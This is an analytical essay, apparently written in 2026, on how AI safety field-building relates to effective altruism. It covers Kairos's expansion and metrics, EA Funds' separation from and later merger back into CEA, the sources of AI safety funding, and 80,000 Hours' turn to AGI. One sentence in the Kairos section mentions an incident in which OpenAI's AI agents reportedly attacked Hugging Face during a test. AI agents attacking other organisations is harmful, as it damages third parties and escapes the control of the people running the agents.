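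The $50 million from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, will pay for a large expansion. Kairos plans to hire regional organisers who each help several groups, to send experienced organisers to stay with newer groups, and to start new groups at leading universities. Kairos Labs, an incubator for new organisations, should begin in early 2027. Another team will take on short projects that do not fit any existing programme.

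Kairos is also piloting Talent Commons, a database in which organisations can share what they know about people who have applied to them or finished their courses. At present, someone may impress a mentor in one programme without the next employer hearing about it. Candidates will be able to see everything on their profile, add to it or leave the system. That should reduce the risk of a poor report following someone between organisations without their knowledge, a concern people had already raised about CEA's complaints team and its advice to funders. But if most employers come to search the database first, candidates who leave it may be hard to find.

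With this expansion, Kairos's work extends well beyond the student group support that CEA used to provide. Kairos now does more of the jobs on Nash's list, including mentoring and some coordination between organisations, but it still runs no general conference or forum.

### What Kairos's figures show

The figures below are Kairos's own. The last column gives reasons why the growth may be weaker evidence of Kairos's impact than it first appears.

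| Measure | Earlier figure | 2026 figure | What else may explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers supported each semester | 15 | Over 100 | Kairos took over the groups' funding in 2025 |
| Applications to a round of SPAR | 2,400, six months before | 6,000 | News about AI, and more weak applications |
| Participants traced to full-time AI safety jobs | None given | About 80 | Some would have found such jobs anyway |
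| Staff | 3 in January | 12 | A larger budget |

The rise in the number of organisers partly reflects the transfer from Open Philanthropy. AI safety organisers who needed money but not advice had no reason to apply to Kairos before July 2025, when it became the obvious place to apply. By that autumn, it had 65 Pathfinder Fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries. The later rise to over 100 is harder to attribute to the transfer, and probably reflects both Kairos's efforts and greater interest among students.

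Kairos acknowledges that outside events helped SPAR. Many applicants mentioned Claude Mythos, a powerful model from the AI company Anthropic, or the incident in July 2026 when OpenAI's AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. Kairos thought the number of strong applications had also risen, but more slowly than the total. It expected to accept well over 500 of the 6,000 applicants, or more than one in twelve.

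Kairos had an AI agent search for what the past participants in its records were doing now. Staff then checked each result and counted only full-time jobs at organisations they considered committed to AI safety. The total was about 80, which Kairos calls conservative. The search could have missed people with common names or little presence online.

It is harder to tell how many of the 80 owe their jobs to Kairos. Kairos believes a large share do, because it meets people early, many had taken part in no other AI safety programme, and it surveys participants before and after. These are reasonable grounds for thinking it had some effect, but the programme accepts one applicant in twelve, so the people it picks were likely to do well without it.

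Kairos could test this by comparing applicants who only just got into SPAR with those who only just missed out. Suppose it followed 100 people from each group, and a year later 12 of those accepted and eight of those rejected had AI safety jobs. SPAR would probably account for about four of the 12 jobs, but a difference of four could easily be chance in groups this small. With thousands of applicants in each round, Kairos could repeat the comparison until the result was fairly clear.

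Student groups also count some of the same successes. *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* (Khire, yix and colleagues, 2026) reports that the group placed more than 15 members in AI safety roles in what it calls an outlier year. If one of those students had also worked on a SPAR project, the group and Kairos could both count the same job, just as fundraising groups can both count a shared donation.

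Kairos's estimate of how long its best participants take to begin useful work also had a large effect on its strategy. When it started, it expected this to take one to three years, and it worried that this might be too slow if AI advanced quickly. It now estimates five to nine months, mostly because people feel more urgency. Some have dropped out of university or left well-paid jobs. The estimate covers only the people Kairos considers most promising, such as the top tenth of SPAR participants, and Kairos admits that this group is hard to define precisely. If people look promising partly because they move quickly, the estimate will be too low for everyone else. It also measures only how soon people start, and a student who leaves university early may be less useful later.

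### Criticisms and replies

Several readers of the announcement were enthusiastic about the team but worried about its plans. One warned that organisations which grow too quickly can become impossible to direct, and advised Kairos to be ready to dismiss people if that happened. Another, who knew little about its internal workings, thought that Kairos was taking on too much and probably overestimated how easily it could recognise success in so many new areas.

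CEA's history gives some support to this worry, since Giving What We Can suffered while CEA was running many projects at once. Kairos has 12 staff for about seven lines of work, counting those it has announced but not yet started. It intends to give its main programmes their own teams, and it is hiring a head for most of the new ones. This remedy worked for Giving What We Can. Kairos hopes to have 18 staff by the end of the year, but new managers will need time to learn the work, and until then the same few people will have to supervise everything.

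Another reader asked how Kairos would avoid helping AI companies move faster. Safety research can make an AI system more reliable and therefore easier to sell. The reader suggested that training more safety researchers could make matters worse if the world most lacks political action.

Someone who runs a university group and knows Kairos's programmes, but does not work there, replied that Kairos screens applicants for whether they care about making AI go well and encourages them to think about whether a job at an AI company would help. The respondent accepted that some people would still end up making AI more capable. But because far fewer people work on safety than on capabilities, they argued, even training one capabilities researcher for every safety researcher would probably be worthwhile, and the real ratio was surely much better. Kairos also helps people who want to work on policy.

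The critic was not satisfied, and asked readers to imagine that AI progress needs nine capabilities researchers for every safety researcher. A simple version of this idea shows why the reply missed the point:

speed of progress = the smaller of (capabilities researchers ÷ 9) and (safety researchers)

Suppose there are 1,000 capabilities researchers and 100 safety researchers. The speed is 100, and the companies have more capabilities researchers than they can use. If Kairos trains ten more safety researchers, the speed rises to 110, even though Kairos has trained nobody to work on capabilities. With only 800 capabilities researchers, the speed would be about 89, and ten more safety researchers would not change it.

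So the argument depends on both the ratio of people trained and whether a shortage of safety work holds companies back, and nobody in the exchange had evidence on the latter. The formula is also too simple, because it treats all safety research as something companies need before they can advance. A researcher who finds a dangerous flaw may delay a product, and research that speeds up progress could still be worth having if it makes the resulting systems much safer.

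There is some evidence that student groups produce capabilities researchers. In the 2023 discussion of AI safety groups, one participant knew of former members who went to work on capabilities because they couldn't or wouldn't find safety jobs. The MIT organiser guessed that groups produced between ten and 50 safety researchers for each capabilities researcher, and someone else doubted the ratio was that good. Kairos's search for former participants' jobs could replace these guesses with a count of those who now work on making AI more capable, but in its announcement Kairos counted only those in jobs it approves of.

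The critic suggested a serious programme to encourage people to leave jobs in which they think they are making things worse. Kairos would find this harder to run than training, because it would have to stay in touch with people for years after they finished its courses.

### What Kairos still shares with EA

Kairos is a separate non-profit with its own name, directors and staff, and CEA no longer runs any of Kairos's programmes. On most of the practical questions that worried organisers in 2023, such as what to call a course or whom to invite, an AI safety group can now get advice from people who do not also have to promote effective altruism.

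Kairos received an early grant of $886,285 from Open Philanthropy, and the $50 million comes from the same funder, now called Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving is also CEA's largest funder, so separating the student groups changed which organisation passes on the money but not who supplies it. Kairos's directors make its decisions, but they made the new plans in close discussion with the funder. Kairos thanks Coefficient Giving's staff for pushing it to be ambitious and for "substantially shaping the strategy underlying our new plans".

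The founders' backgrounds also overlap with EA. Besides working at CEA, Covarrubias was a software engineer at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close ties to the movement. This probably helped at the start, because he knew how CEA's mentoring worked and the funder could ask people it trusted about him. AI Safety Support's founders may have lacked such references.

Some of the recruits come from EA too, since many AI safety groups grew out of EA groups and Kairos still announces its programmes on the EA Forum. Kairos has not published what share do, though it could ask SPAR applicants whether they came from EA.

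## EA Funds and the question of separate money

Kairos left CEA but kept the same main funder. EA Funds shows how hard it is to separate the funding as well as the organisation. It is the only project in these cases that left CEA's management and later returned.

### Two funds with overlapping purposes

CEA started EA Funds in 2017 and developed it largely while taking part in Y Combinator, an American start-up programme. Donors choose a fund, and its managers recommend grants. Of the four funds, the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports the EA community, each made about $10 million in grants in 2022.

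The Long-Term Future Fund could support anything that might improve the distant future, but in its last few years it focused mostly on AI risk. Lundin (2026), in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, reports that the Long-Term Future Fund made over 820 grants worth just under $35 million. That total is an upper limit on what it gave to AI safety. The Infrastructure Fund's contribution to AI safety is harder to measure, because a grant to a university EA group might help produce an AI safety researcher, a vaccine scientist or a donor to animal charities.

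Both areas already had a much bigger funder in Open Philanthropy. Nick Beckstead, who worked there, once managed both the Long-Term Future Fund and a fund for the EA community. He was supposed to use them for grants he wanted to make but could not fund through Open Philanthropy. As he explained in *EA Funds*, an update from CEA, he found fewer of these than he expected, and he stepped down. A second fund adds little if its manager can already get most good proposals funded elsewhere.

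In 2020 EA Funds got its own management, as Giving What We Can did. CEA wanted more focus and hoped to avoid repeating its mistakes in running the funds and communicating about them. Both projects stayed in the same legal entity.

### An attempt at distance in 2023

Three years later, EA Funds was arguably closer to Open Philanthropy than to CEA. Asya Bergal chaired the Long-Term Future Fund and Max Daniel chaired the Infrastructure Fund, and both also worked at Open Philanthropy. Their supervisor there, Claire Zabel, sat on Effective Ventures' British board and regularly advised Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds. Open Philanthropy had paid all of EA Funds' operating costs over the previous year and a substantial part of the two funds' grant budgets.

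In August 2023 Parikh announced a plan to separate EA Funds from Open Philanthropy in *EA Funds organisational update* (Parikh, 2023). He hoped that small projects would depend less on one funder and that people would be more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy. EA Funds could also back work that Open Philanthropy thought less promising. Parikh said that Daniel would step down immediately and Bergal in October, and that he himself would start meeting a different board member. Ordinary fund managers could still work for both organisations.

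For six months, Open Philanthropy would add $2 for every $1 that other donors gave to either fund, up to $3.5 million per fund. The table shows Parikh's monthly estimates.

| Fund | Could usefully spend | Expected donations | Total with matching | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund | $1 million | $120,000 | $360,000 | $640,000 |
| Infrastructure Fund | $800,000 | $67,000 | $200,000 | $600,000 |

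The match excluded very large donors because Zabel thought including them might make the funds more dependent on the field's existing backers. She also warned against reading the match as a strong endorsement. The match was meant to make the amount Open Philanthropy gave depend on other people's judgement of the funds.

The plan could make the funds' decisions more independent sooner than it could make their income independent. A fund that used the whole match would still get $3.5 million, two-thirds of the total, from Open Philanthropy and $1.75 million from other donors.

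By 21 December the Long-Term Future Fund had used all of its matching money. The Infrastructure Fund had drawn only $1.3 million, and staff expected it to miss the January deadline. Donors may have found a fund that mostly supported AI safety easier to understand than one for the EA community, whose reputation FTX had damaged. But the two funds also had different managers and different existing supporters, so this is weak evidence that a single cause attracts more money.

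Some readers doubted the motives for the plan. One asked whether Open Philanthropy just wanted to give less, and compared the match to the large final grant it made when it left criminal justice reform. Another, a long-standing donor, had come to see both funds as a "slush fund" for Open Philanthropy and Effective Ventures to give to their friends. The donor later conceded that this impression might be out of date, and perhaps unfair to the Long-Term Future Fund. When a staff member asked for examples of bad grants, the donor would discuss them only in private. The accusation is unproven, but it shows how one fund's reputation can affect another under the same name.

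EA Funds was also badly prepared to find new donors. A member of its team estimated that it spent about 100 times as long evaluating grants as raising money.

### Back into CEA

In April 2025 EA Funds and CEA had to decide what to do as Effective Ventures wound down. *EA Funds and CEA are merging* (Parikh, Robinson and Howie, 2025) announced that they would leave Effective Ventures as one organisation, called CEA.

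The practical reason for combining EA Funds with CEA was that EA Funds had two full-time employees and moved more than $10 million a year. It made grants in several countries under complicated rules, and most of its grantmakers were part-time contractors. CEA was already hiring finance and legal staff for its own departure, and one organisation would need only one set of legal entities. Parikh and his co-authors thought EA Funds was more likely to survive inside CEA than alone.

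They also wanted a fund because it could help CEA with its goals of growing the EA community, improving the community's reputation and finding more sources of money for it. CEA could advertise the fund through its conferences and website.

Donors kept some protection, because each fund's money remained restricted to that fund and its managers would still recommend the grants, subject to CEA's legal checks. The funds would not pay CEA's running costs. The 2023 plan had partly succeeded, since Open Philanthropy no longer paid for any of the grants. But Open Philanthropy still paid for operations, and its *EA Funds operating expenses 2025* records two grants for this totalling $602,000.

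Hardly anyone objected in the comments. Karolina Sarek, who chaired the Animal Welfare Fund, welcomed the extra help with fundraising and said her fund would still choose its grants independently. The most serious objection came from the announcement itself, in which Parikh and his co-authors admitted that the merger might make it harder for projects that competed with CEA to get money. For example, someone might want to start a mentoring scheme for EA student groups because CEA's is poor. The Infrastructure Fund would be an obvious place to apply, but its managers would now be working for CEA. Parikh and his co-authors replied that they were not trying to protect CEA from competition and would welcome other good funders, but accepted that they could not rule out bias entirely.

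They also worried that CEA would lose focus, one of the reasons for separating in 2020, but argued that it now had more staff and better systems. Some of these staff were already busy with CEA's own departure from Effective Ventures, and EA Funds stopped processing new grants for two months that summer.

EA Funds had run itself for almost five years but had never been its own charity, so the reversal is better evidence of the difficulty of legal independence than of the value of separate management. Giving What We Can faced the same paperwork with a larger team and chose to leave on its own.

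### The AI fund loses its managers

Fifteen months after the announcement, the Long-Term Future Fund's managers resigned and closed the fund. Parikh (2026), in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, gave several reasons, including that other funders now made many small AI safety grants and that the managers had found other work that seemed more valuable to them.

His third reason was that unusual grants were difficult to make inside CEA. Parikh was often most excited about grants to individuals, companies or projects close to politics. These grants took a lot of legal work and could harm CEA's reputation. Over time, he found himself considering only grants that CEA could easily handle. He thought CEA's caution was reasonable but did not want to work that way himself.

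This is the strongest objection to the merger, although Parikh made it only afterwards. The merger may not have caused the problem, because CEA had expected its checks to resemble those of Effective Ventures. An independent fund would also need lawyers, but if one of its grants went wrong, it would not harm a conference team and an online forum as well.

CEA replaced the fund with the Transformative AI Fund, which covers AI alone and has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin. He hopes to copy the Animal Welfare Fund, whose recent growth he attributes mainly to Sarek's decision to run it full-time and hire a team. The old fund gave the new one about $0.9 million to start with. The old fund's managers kept control of the other $2.8 million and planned to distribute much of it through Lightcone Commons, a new platform that one of them, Oliver Habryka, had founded. Lightcone had waived its fees, but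 a commenter pointed out that in such a small field much of the money would probably still go to friends and former colleagues.

Parikh wanted a new name because he thought the old fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) agrees, and does not apply its evaluation of the old fund to the new one. The change was awkward for small donors because Giving What We Can had relied on only two funds in this area, and the other, run by Longview Philanthropy, closed the same year. Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* (2026) explains that a public fund for several causes needs sustained attention, while Longview is better at advising major donors. Giving What We Can approached eight possible replacements, but only a nuclear weapons fund was ready for evaluation in 2026.

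### Who pays for AI safety in 2026

The Long-Term Future Fund had become a small part of AI safety funding well before it closed. The following totals come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which Manifund, a small grant-making platform, compiles partly from public records and partly from best guesses. They cover AI safety in general, because most funders do not report field-building separately.

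| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Major donors whom it advises |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100 million | More than a dozen donors |
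| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $45 million | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million | Several donors |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly Long-Term Future Fund) | $1.2 million | $4 million | Public donations and the seed grant |

Coefficient Giving supplied about 72 per cent of the money recorded for the 13 funders on Manifund's list in 2025, and should supply about 54 per cent in 2026. These shares are rough because some money appears twice, the 2025 list has gaps, and Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general. Its share may be falling, but its spending has grown greatly. Longterm Wiki cites an estimate that Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023.

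Several funders now support only AI safety. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes fast grants to fill urgent gaps, and the German investor Jan Beckers has committed €50 million over three to seven years to another fund. Others give mostly to AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* classifies 86 per cent of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 money as going to AI, based on the recipients' websites. The Hewlett Foundation (2026), a large American foundation outside the EA and AI safety communities, has also announced $100 million for work on emerging technology and security.

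In field-building, Coefficient increasingly gives money to specialists who then make the smaller grants. As well as backing Kairos, it handed its career-change programme to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, in September 2026. By November BlueDot had made more than 1,200 grants totalling about $9 million. Applicants now deal with BlueDot instead of Coefficient, but Coefficient still supports the programme and gave BlueDot $25.6 million in 2025.

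### Donors from AI companies

Far more money may come from people who work at AI companies. All seven founders of Anthropic have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, as Fortune (2026) reported. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued these pledges at about $37.8 billion, using the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion. According to NDTV's *Co-founders pledged to donate 80% of our wealth*, Anthropic's staff have also pledged shares worth billions, which the company will match.

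Nobody knows how much of this will reach AI safety, or when. The shares could lose value, and donors may prefer global health or political campaigns. Lundin expects a large increase anyway, and thinks the field will have too few organisations to spend the money well. He argues that this makes early grants important, because a first $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project happens.

These donors would make AI safety less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna but create conflicts of interest. Some AI safety groups evaluate Anthropic's models or argue for laws that would restrict the company. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies and their executives for this reason, but Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. Critics also expect Anthropic employees to favour groups that do not want to slow the industry down.

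New donors may not bring new opinions either. Karnofsky, formerly of Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of its founders. Coefficient has admitted that it holds "a concentrated share" of philanthropic money for AI safety, and has asked others to correct its blind spots. Transformer, itself funded mainly by Coefficient, points out that this will not happen if Anthropic's employees let Coefficient decide where their donations go. Coefficient already invites donors who give over $250,000 a year to join its funds.

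### Two budgets for one community

How a funder divides its money internally can also affect community building. By 2023 Open Philanthropy had two teams funding this work, one under Zabel from a longtermist point of view and one under James Snowden for global health and wellbeing. The New York organiser who worried about replacing general EA groups thought this division had shaped EA community building "possibly more so than any other structural decision in EA".

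Teams with separate money could each turn down a group that is worth funding overall. Suppose a city's EA group costs $100,000 a year. The longtermist team thinks it does $70,000 worth of good for the long-term future, and the global health team thinks it does $60,000 worth for global health. The group is worth $130,000 in total, but neither team would pay for it alone. The longtermist team would fund an AI safety group that costs the same and that it values at $110,000, even though that group does less good overall.

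The teams could avoid this by sharing the cost, but each would have to notice the other's benefit and agree on a price. A third team responsible for EA as a whole could also solve the problem. In the 2023 working group's survey, five of the eight members wanted Open Philanthropy to create such a programme, two disagreed and one was neutral.

EA Funds is an example of the mismatch. Open Philanthropy paid for EA Funds' operations from a budget for catastrophic risks, although two of the four funds dealt with global health and animals. This did not stop the payments, but it meant that a team focused on one set of problems was judging an organisation that worked on several.

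The organiser offered the claim as an impression and did not compare the division with other decisions. The division plausibly made general EA groups harder to fund, but FTX's collapse and rapid progress in AI also pushed funders towards single causes, so it is hard to know how much difference the two budgets made.

### Comparing causes or specialising

The main argument for a shared fund is that its managers can compare causes and move money to where it will do the most good. In 2026, for example, Coefficient raised its planned support for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, partly because it expected others to donate more in future. A foundation restricted to AI safety could not have done this, even if it had run out of good AI projects.

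That flexibility is a risk for the people who depend on the money. In *An update from Good Ventures*, Berger (2024) announced that Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation would stop funding several areas. Those areas made up less than 5 per cent of the foundation's annual grants, but an organisation working in one of them could lose most of its income.

EA Funds never had the flexibility to move money between funds, because each donation stayed in the fund the donor chose. If the Long-Term Future Fund had run short of good applications, its managers could not have given the surplus to the Infrastructure Fund. The four funds shared administration and a reputation, but not money. Making the AI fund independent would therefore have done little to reduce the ability to compare causes, but the fund would have lost help with payments and legal checks, which a small fund can hardly do without.

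A specialised fund can hire people who know one field well and appeal to donors who care about AI but not EA. It also leaves donors to compare causes themselves. A donor with $10,000 must decide how to split it between AI safety and malaria before choosing a specialist fund for each.

Lightcone Commons is a compromise in which donors share the evaluation but keep their money separate. Evaluators rank the projects, and each donor decides how much weight to give each evaluator. Donors who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to their total contributions. For example, if one donor has put in $10 million and another $5 million, and both want to fund a $300,000 project, they pay $200,000 and $100,000. However, the evaluators include Parikh, Habryka and Lundin, so Lundin may again evaluate applicants who failed to impress him at the Transformative AI Fund.

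Having several funders also protects an organisation less if they share a donor. Moskovitz supplied $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. An AI safety group might receive $300,000 from Coefficient, $100,000 from BlueDot and $100,000 from that round. If Moskovitz and Tuna stopped giving, it could lose the whole Coefficient grant, about $46,000 of the Survival and Flourishing Fund grant and perhaps some of BlueDot's. Having three funders would still protect it from one evaluator's bad judgement, because the other two might disagree.

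## 80,000 Hours and the case for staying together

Unlike Kairos, which took the AI safety student groups out of an EA organisation, 80,000 Hours kept its ties to EA while turning its work towards AI. It gives careers advice through a website, a podcast, a job board and individual calls, and is named after the rough number of hours in a working life. In March 2025 it announced that it would focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a human expert. Eleven days later it completed its legal separation from Effective Ventures, for different reasons.

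### What 80,000 Hours changed

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, and its advisers already gave priority to people interested in AI. But it would now do very little new work on anything else. 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* explains that AGI by 2030 had become plausible, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. Governments had not yet settled the laws on AGI, so there was still time to influence them. 80,000 Hours also had too few writers and researchers to cover AI well, and wanted to do that before covering other topics.

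The programmes changed most where work on other causes took staff time away from AI. Adding jobs unrelated to AI hardly slows the search for AI jobs, so the job board would keep listing them, but they would have to meet a higher standard. Writing an article about factory farming takes time that the writer could spend on AI, so 80,000 Hours expected to publish almost no new articles on such topics. Its old articles and podcast episodes would stay online, perhaps less prominently, and it would still publish its general career guide as a book. Staff would also cover other problems that AI could make worse, such as engineered pandemics. For everything else, 80,000 Hours pointed readers to two smaller advice services, Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good, and suggested that somebody start one for biosecurity or nuclear weapons.

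In *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, posted on the EA Forum, Bowerman (2025) assured readers that staff had used EA values to make the decision. Arden Koehler, who runs the website, guessed that 80,000 Hours would bring at least slightly fewer people into EA as a result. For example, she had dropped a planned update to its article on building EA. But the website would keep its links to the EA Forum, and the newsletter would still advertise EA Global. Although EA had come to rely on 80,000 Hours for many of its recruits, Koehler added that growing EA had not been one of the organisation's targets in her five years there. It was a side effect of helping people find useful careers.

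### How readers responded

In a popular reply, a reader named Rockwell expected the AI work to be valuable but wanted it to have a new name. 80,000 Hours had spent thirteen years building a reputation and a high search ranking, which smaller services could not soon match. Rockwell wanted at least a small team to keep advising people on every cause under the old name.

Cody Fenwick of 80,000 Hours answered that staff had considered a separate website for AI and might still build one. The harder question was what to do with the existing staff and website, because the website did not convey how urgent they thought AI was. A second name would not have solved the shortage of writers. But Fenwick accepted that 80,000 Hours might reach fewer of its usual readers, which could even reduce its impact on AI. That is a good argument for Rockwell's plan, since someone who arrives wanting to do good in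 general may end up working on AI after reading about several causes.

Another reader, who worked on AI full-time, was disappointed for a similar reason. This reader cited the EA Survey, in which about 30 per cent of people who identified with EA said they would not have got involved if EA had not focused on their top cause. Most respondents' top cause was something other than existential risk. People are poor judges of what they would have done, and the survey reached only those who had joined. Still, the figure suggests that an organisation presenting a single cause will lose some people. Koehler agreed this was plausible, but hoped to gain older readers and people who respond to urgency.

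Noah Birnbaum's university EA group in Chicago encouraged students who finished its introductory course to apply for a call with 80,000 Hours. The organisers were already uneasy about presenting the calls as advice on all EA careers, and now expected to send students elsewhere. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, thought the change was an improvement because 80,000 Hours was now open about where its advice led.

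A commenter named Jason replied that there is more than one honest way to advise people. An adviser whose job is to help students reach their own goals can help one find a good job working on malaria while privately believing that AI matters more, much as a therapist withholds some opinions from clients. But if the adviser's job is to fill the most valuable posts, the adviser should tell the student so at the start. 80,000 Hours had always been somewhere between the two, and Jason thought it was moving towards the second.

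Oscar Howie, chief of staff to CEA's chief executive, confirmed that CEA would stay principles-first and expected it to fill some of the gaps. A reader called untanglerfish wanted 80,000 Hours to promise to return to its broader focus if AI fell short of a stated benchmark by 2030, or if investment fell below a stated amount. The announcement mentioned plans to look for warning signs but gave no figures. A public promise would have reassured people working on other causes, though 80,000 Hours might have few staff left by 2030 who knew about those causes.

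### Koehler's argument for EA

Six months later, Koehler (2025), in *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well*, argued that teaching EA ideas and bringing people into the community is worthwhile even if the only goal is to make AI go well. She wrote the memo for that year's Meta Coordination Forum. It gives her own view rather than her employer's, though her view helps shape the website's strategy.

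Her starting point was that no one knows much about which work on AI will help. She saw the field as more like a start-up testing its first products than a factory that only needs more workers. People therefore have to keep reconsidering what they are doing, often without an institution to guide them. She granted that some plans are now clearer, such as those for controlling advanced chips, but said researchers had only recently begun to study other dangers, such as a small group using AI to seize power.

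Koehler also thought the field needs a movement that talks openly about right and wrong. Advanced AI may raise questions that ordinary morality does not settle, such as whether AI systems should have rights, or whether it would be good for the United States to win a race to build AGI. There is also a lot of money, status and political power in AI, and a community that admires people for doing the right thing can help them resist it. In response to the objection that people can behave well without discussing morality, Koehler said this works better in familiar situations, where people can rely on habits shaped by earlier moral thinking.

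She thought EA was reasonably good at both. Its members keep arguing about what to work on, and they have produced new moral ideas, such as concern for the welfare of insects. The table shows how she compared EA with three other communities, including the School for Moral Ambition, a newer movement for people who want their careers to do more good. She warned that she did not know the other three well.

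| Community | Prepares people for new problems | Openly moral | Produces new moral ideas | Focuses on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism | Somewhat | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Rationalists | Yes | Less than EA; more interested in good reasoning | Yes | Yes |
| AI safety outside those two | Doubtful | Doubtful | No | Yes |
| School for Moral Ambition | Perhaps | Yes | Not yet | No |

Koehler admitted that EA also gets distracted by money, power and fashion, and that constantly reconsidering its priorities has drawbacks. She saw a case for a new movement devoted to making AI go well, but thought building one would take a long time, would probably fail and might confuse people. She would also be happy for the AI safety community to become more like EA.

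Colleagues at the meeting added anonymous comments, most of which supported her. One commenter thought EA was unnecessary for recruiting people to AI safety only during a very short period, between the time when people had to be unusual to take the problem seriously and the time when they would face hard choices about what kind of future to create. Another said that many of the people they were most excited about had come through EA, even though there had been time for that to change. Someone replied that this depended heavily on how much one values people from outside EA who take jobs at AI companies, particularly Anthropic.

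A more awkward comment was that teaching EA's concepts does little by itself, and that EA is useful mainly because it attracts people who already like such ideas and connects them. If that is right, an AI safety organisation could get much of the benefit by choosing the same sort of people and introducing them to each other, without mentioning EA. Koehler's case is stronger if the teaching itself changes how people think, but nobody in the discussion had evidence on this.

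Commenting on the memo, Caleb Parikh of EA Funds made the bolder claim that the vast majority of people doing the best work in AI safety shared EA's values, and he named more than a dozen examples. He included some people who shared those values but would not call themselves effective altruists, so his list is better evidence that the values matter than that the community does. Another commenter pointed out that EA organisations had decided which work was best and then encouraged people in EA to do it. It would therefore be unsurprising to find many effective altruists doing that work.

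Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thought EA had already failed to help people resist money and status. She called its AI safety work "a talent program for Anthropic". Ben West answered that, in his experience, effective altruists made up over 80 per cent of the people on the least glamorous AI safety projects, but usually under 25 per cent of safety teams at AI companies. These impressions do not contradict Elmore, because the companies' teams may be much larger. For example, a hypothetical company team of 200 that is 20 per cent EA would include 40 effective altruists, while a project of ten that is 80 per cent EA would include eight.

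David Manheim added that belonging to one community of friends seemed to have made people less willing to oppose the companies. Koehler's memo does not address this drawback of staying together. Separate organisations might not remove it, since the same people could stay friends.

### Losing sight of the purpose

Matt Reardon, a former adviser at 80,000 Hours, agreed with Koehler about what EA adds but feared that people were already abandoning it. In *The soul of EA is in trouble* (May 2025), he complained that many people and organisations treated EA as something they no longer needed once it had pointed them to AI. His main example was 80,000 Hours, which had taught people to compare causes but now seemed to consider the comparison finished.

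Reardon did not think everyone in AI safety had to advertise a connection with EA, but he worried about what happens to people's aims when they stop discussing them. For example, an organisation might work on popular questions to gain credibility, planning to use its influence against extinction risks later. By then it may have hired people who never cared about those risks, or its founders may have come to enjoy being influential. A reader added that the organisation might wait too long, always wanting a little more influence before it acts.

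Reardon's evidence was thin. He opened with a retreat where only three or four of about 25 people were vegetarian, when he would once have expected about 70 per cent, but he said he had fictionalised the story. He had also met several people who had finished BlueDot's AI safety course without seeming to know that anyone was concerned about existential risk. That is a failure if the course is meant to prevent human extinction, though someone with a broader idea of AI safety might be content if they had learned about discrimination or privacy. Reardon did not think matters had reached a crisis.

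Koehler replied that every organisation has to aim at something more specific than "the good". 80,000 Hours had aimed at career changes in general but now aimed at those that help with AI. Her team wanted readers to understand AI's potential, adopt EA's way of thinking and move into better jobs, even though teaching all this would make the website more complicated and put some people off. Bowerman, the chief executive, had recently spent several weeks comparing problems within AI, such as coups and the welfare of AI systems.

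Reardon still doubted that 80,000 Hours could emphasise both the method and the answer. Koehler's examples show that her colleagues were still asking what to do about AI. But someone who compares AI coups with AI welfare won't learn whether malaria or factory farming deserves the effort more. Reardon wanted a prominent organisation to keep comparing AI with other problems, and 80,000 Hours had become less suited to doing so.

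### MacAskill's third way

MacAskill also wrote a memo for the 2025 meeting and published it that October. He described two attitudes he disliked. Some people expected EA to fade away now that it had drawn attention to AI, while others wanted it to return to global health, animal welfare and effective giving. He proposed that EA keep its existing causes and take on the problems of advanced AI that the AI safety field neglects. These include what character AI systems should have, how people should treat systems that might have interests of their own, and who should govern activity in space.

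He suggested devoting at least 30 per cent of EA's teaching to these and similar topics, and thought about half of EA's online debate could be about the arrival of AGI. About 15 per cent of people in EA might work mainly on causes outside the familiar ones at first, rising to 30 per cent or more. AI safety already had training programmes, and some employers offered starting pay of around $1 million a year including shares. The neglected areas had almost no way for newcomers to enter, which also makes his plan difficult because few organisations there could hire them. He expected most interested people to begin other careers and switch later.

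In 2023 he had suggested a separate movement for AI safety so that it would not take over EA. By 2025 the field had its own institutions, yet he felt it was still "eating" EA in some ways. The two positions are compatible if AI safety grows separately while EA studies what that field leaves out. He still wanted EA to be useful if AI progress slows, and planned to reconsider his own focus after about five years. But his emphasis had shifted considerably. He had earlier wanted to relieve the pressure on EA to focus on AI, and now wanted to make AI a main subject of EA's debates. People in global health who felt crowded out by AI safety might not feel much better if topics such as space governance took its place.

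MacAskill opposed founding another movement for the new topics, for much the same reasons as Koehler. He also thought that universities had probably gone too far in replacing EA groups with AI safety groups. A typical member is about 20 and, by his estimate, needs three years to start contributing to AI safety, which may be too late if AGI comes soon. Many of the neglected problems would still matter then. Kairos estimates a much shorter time for its most promising participants, so this argument is weaker for the strongest students. MacAskill accepted that AI safety groups could now take advantage of a surge of interest that EA groups would miss. Where possible, he wanted universities to have both kinds of group, with some joint events.

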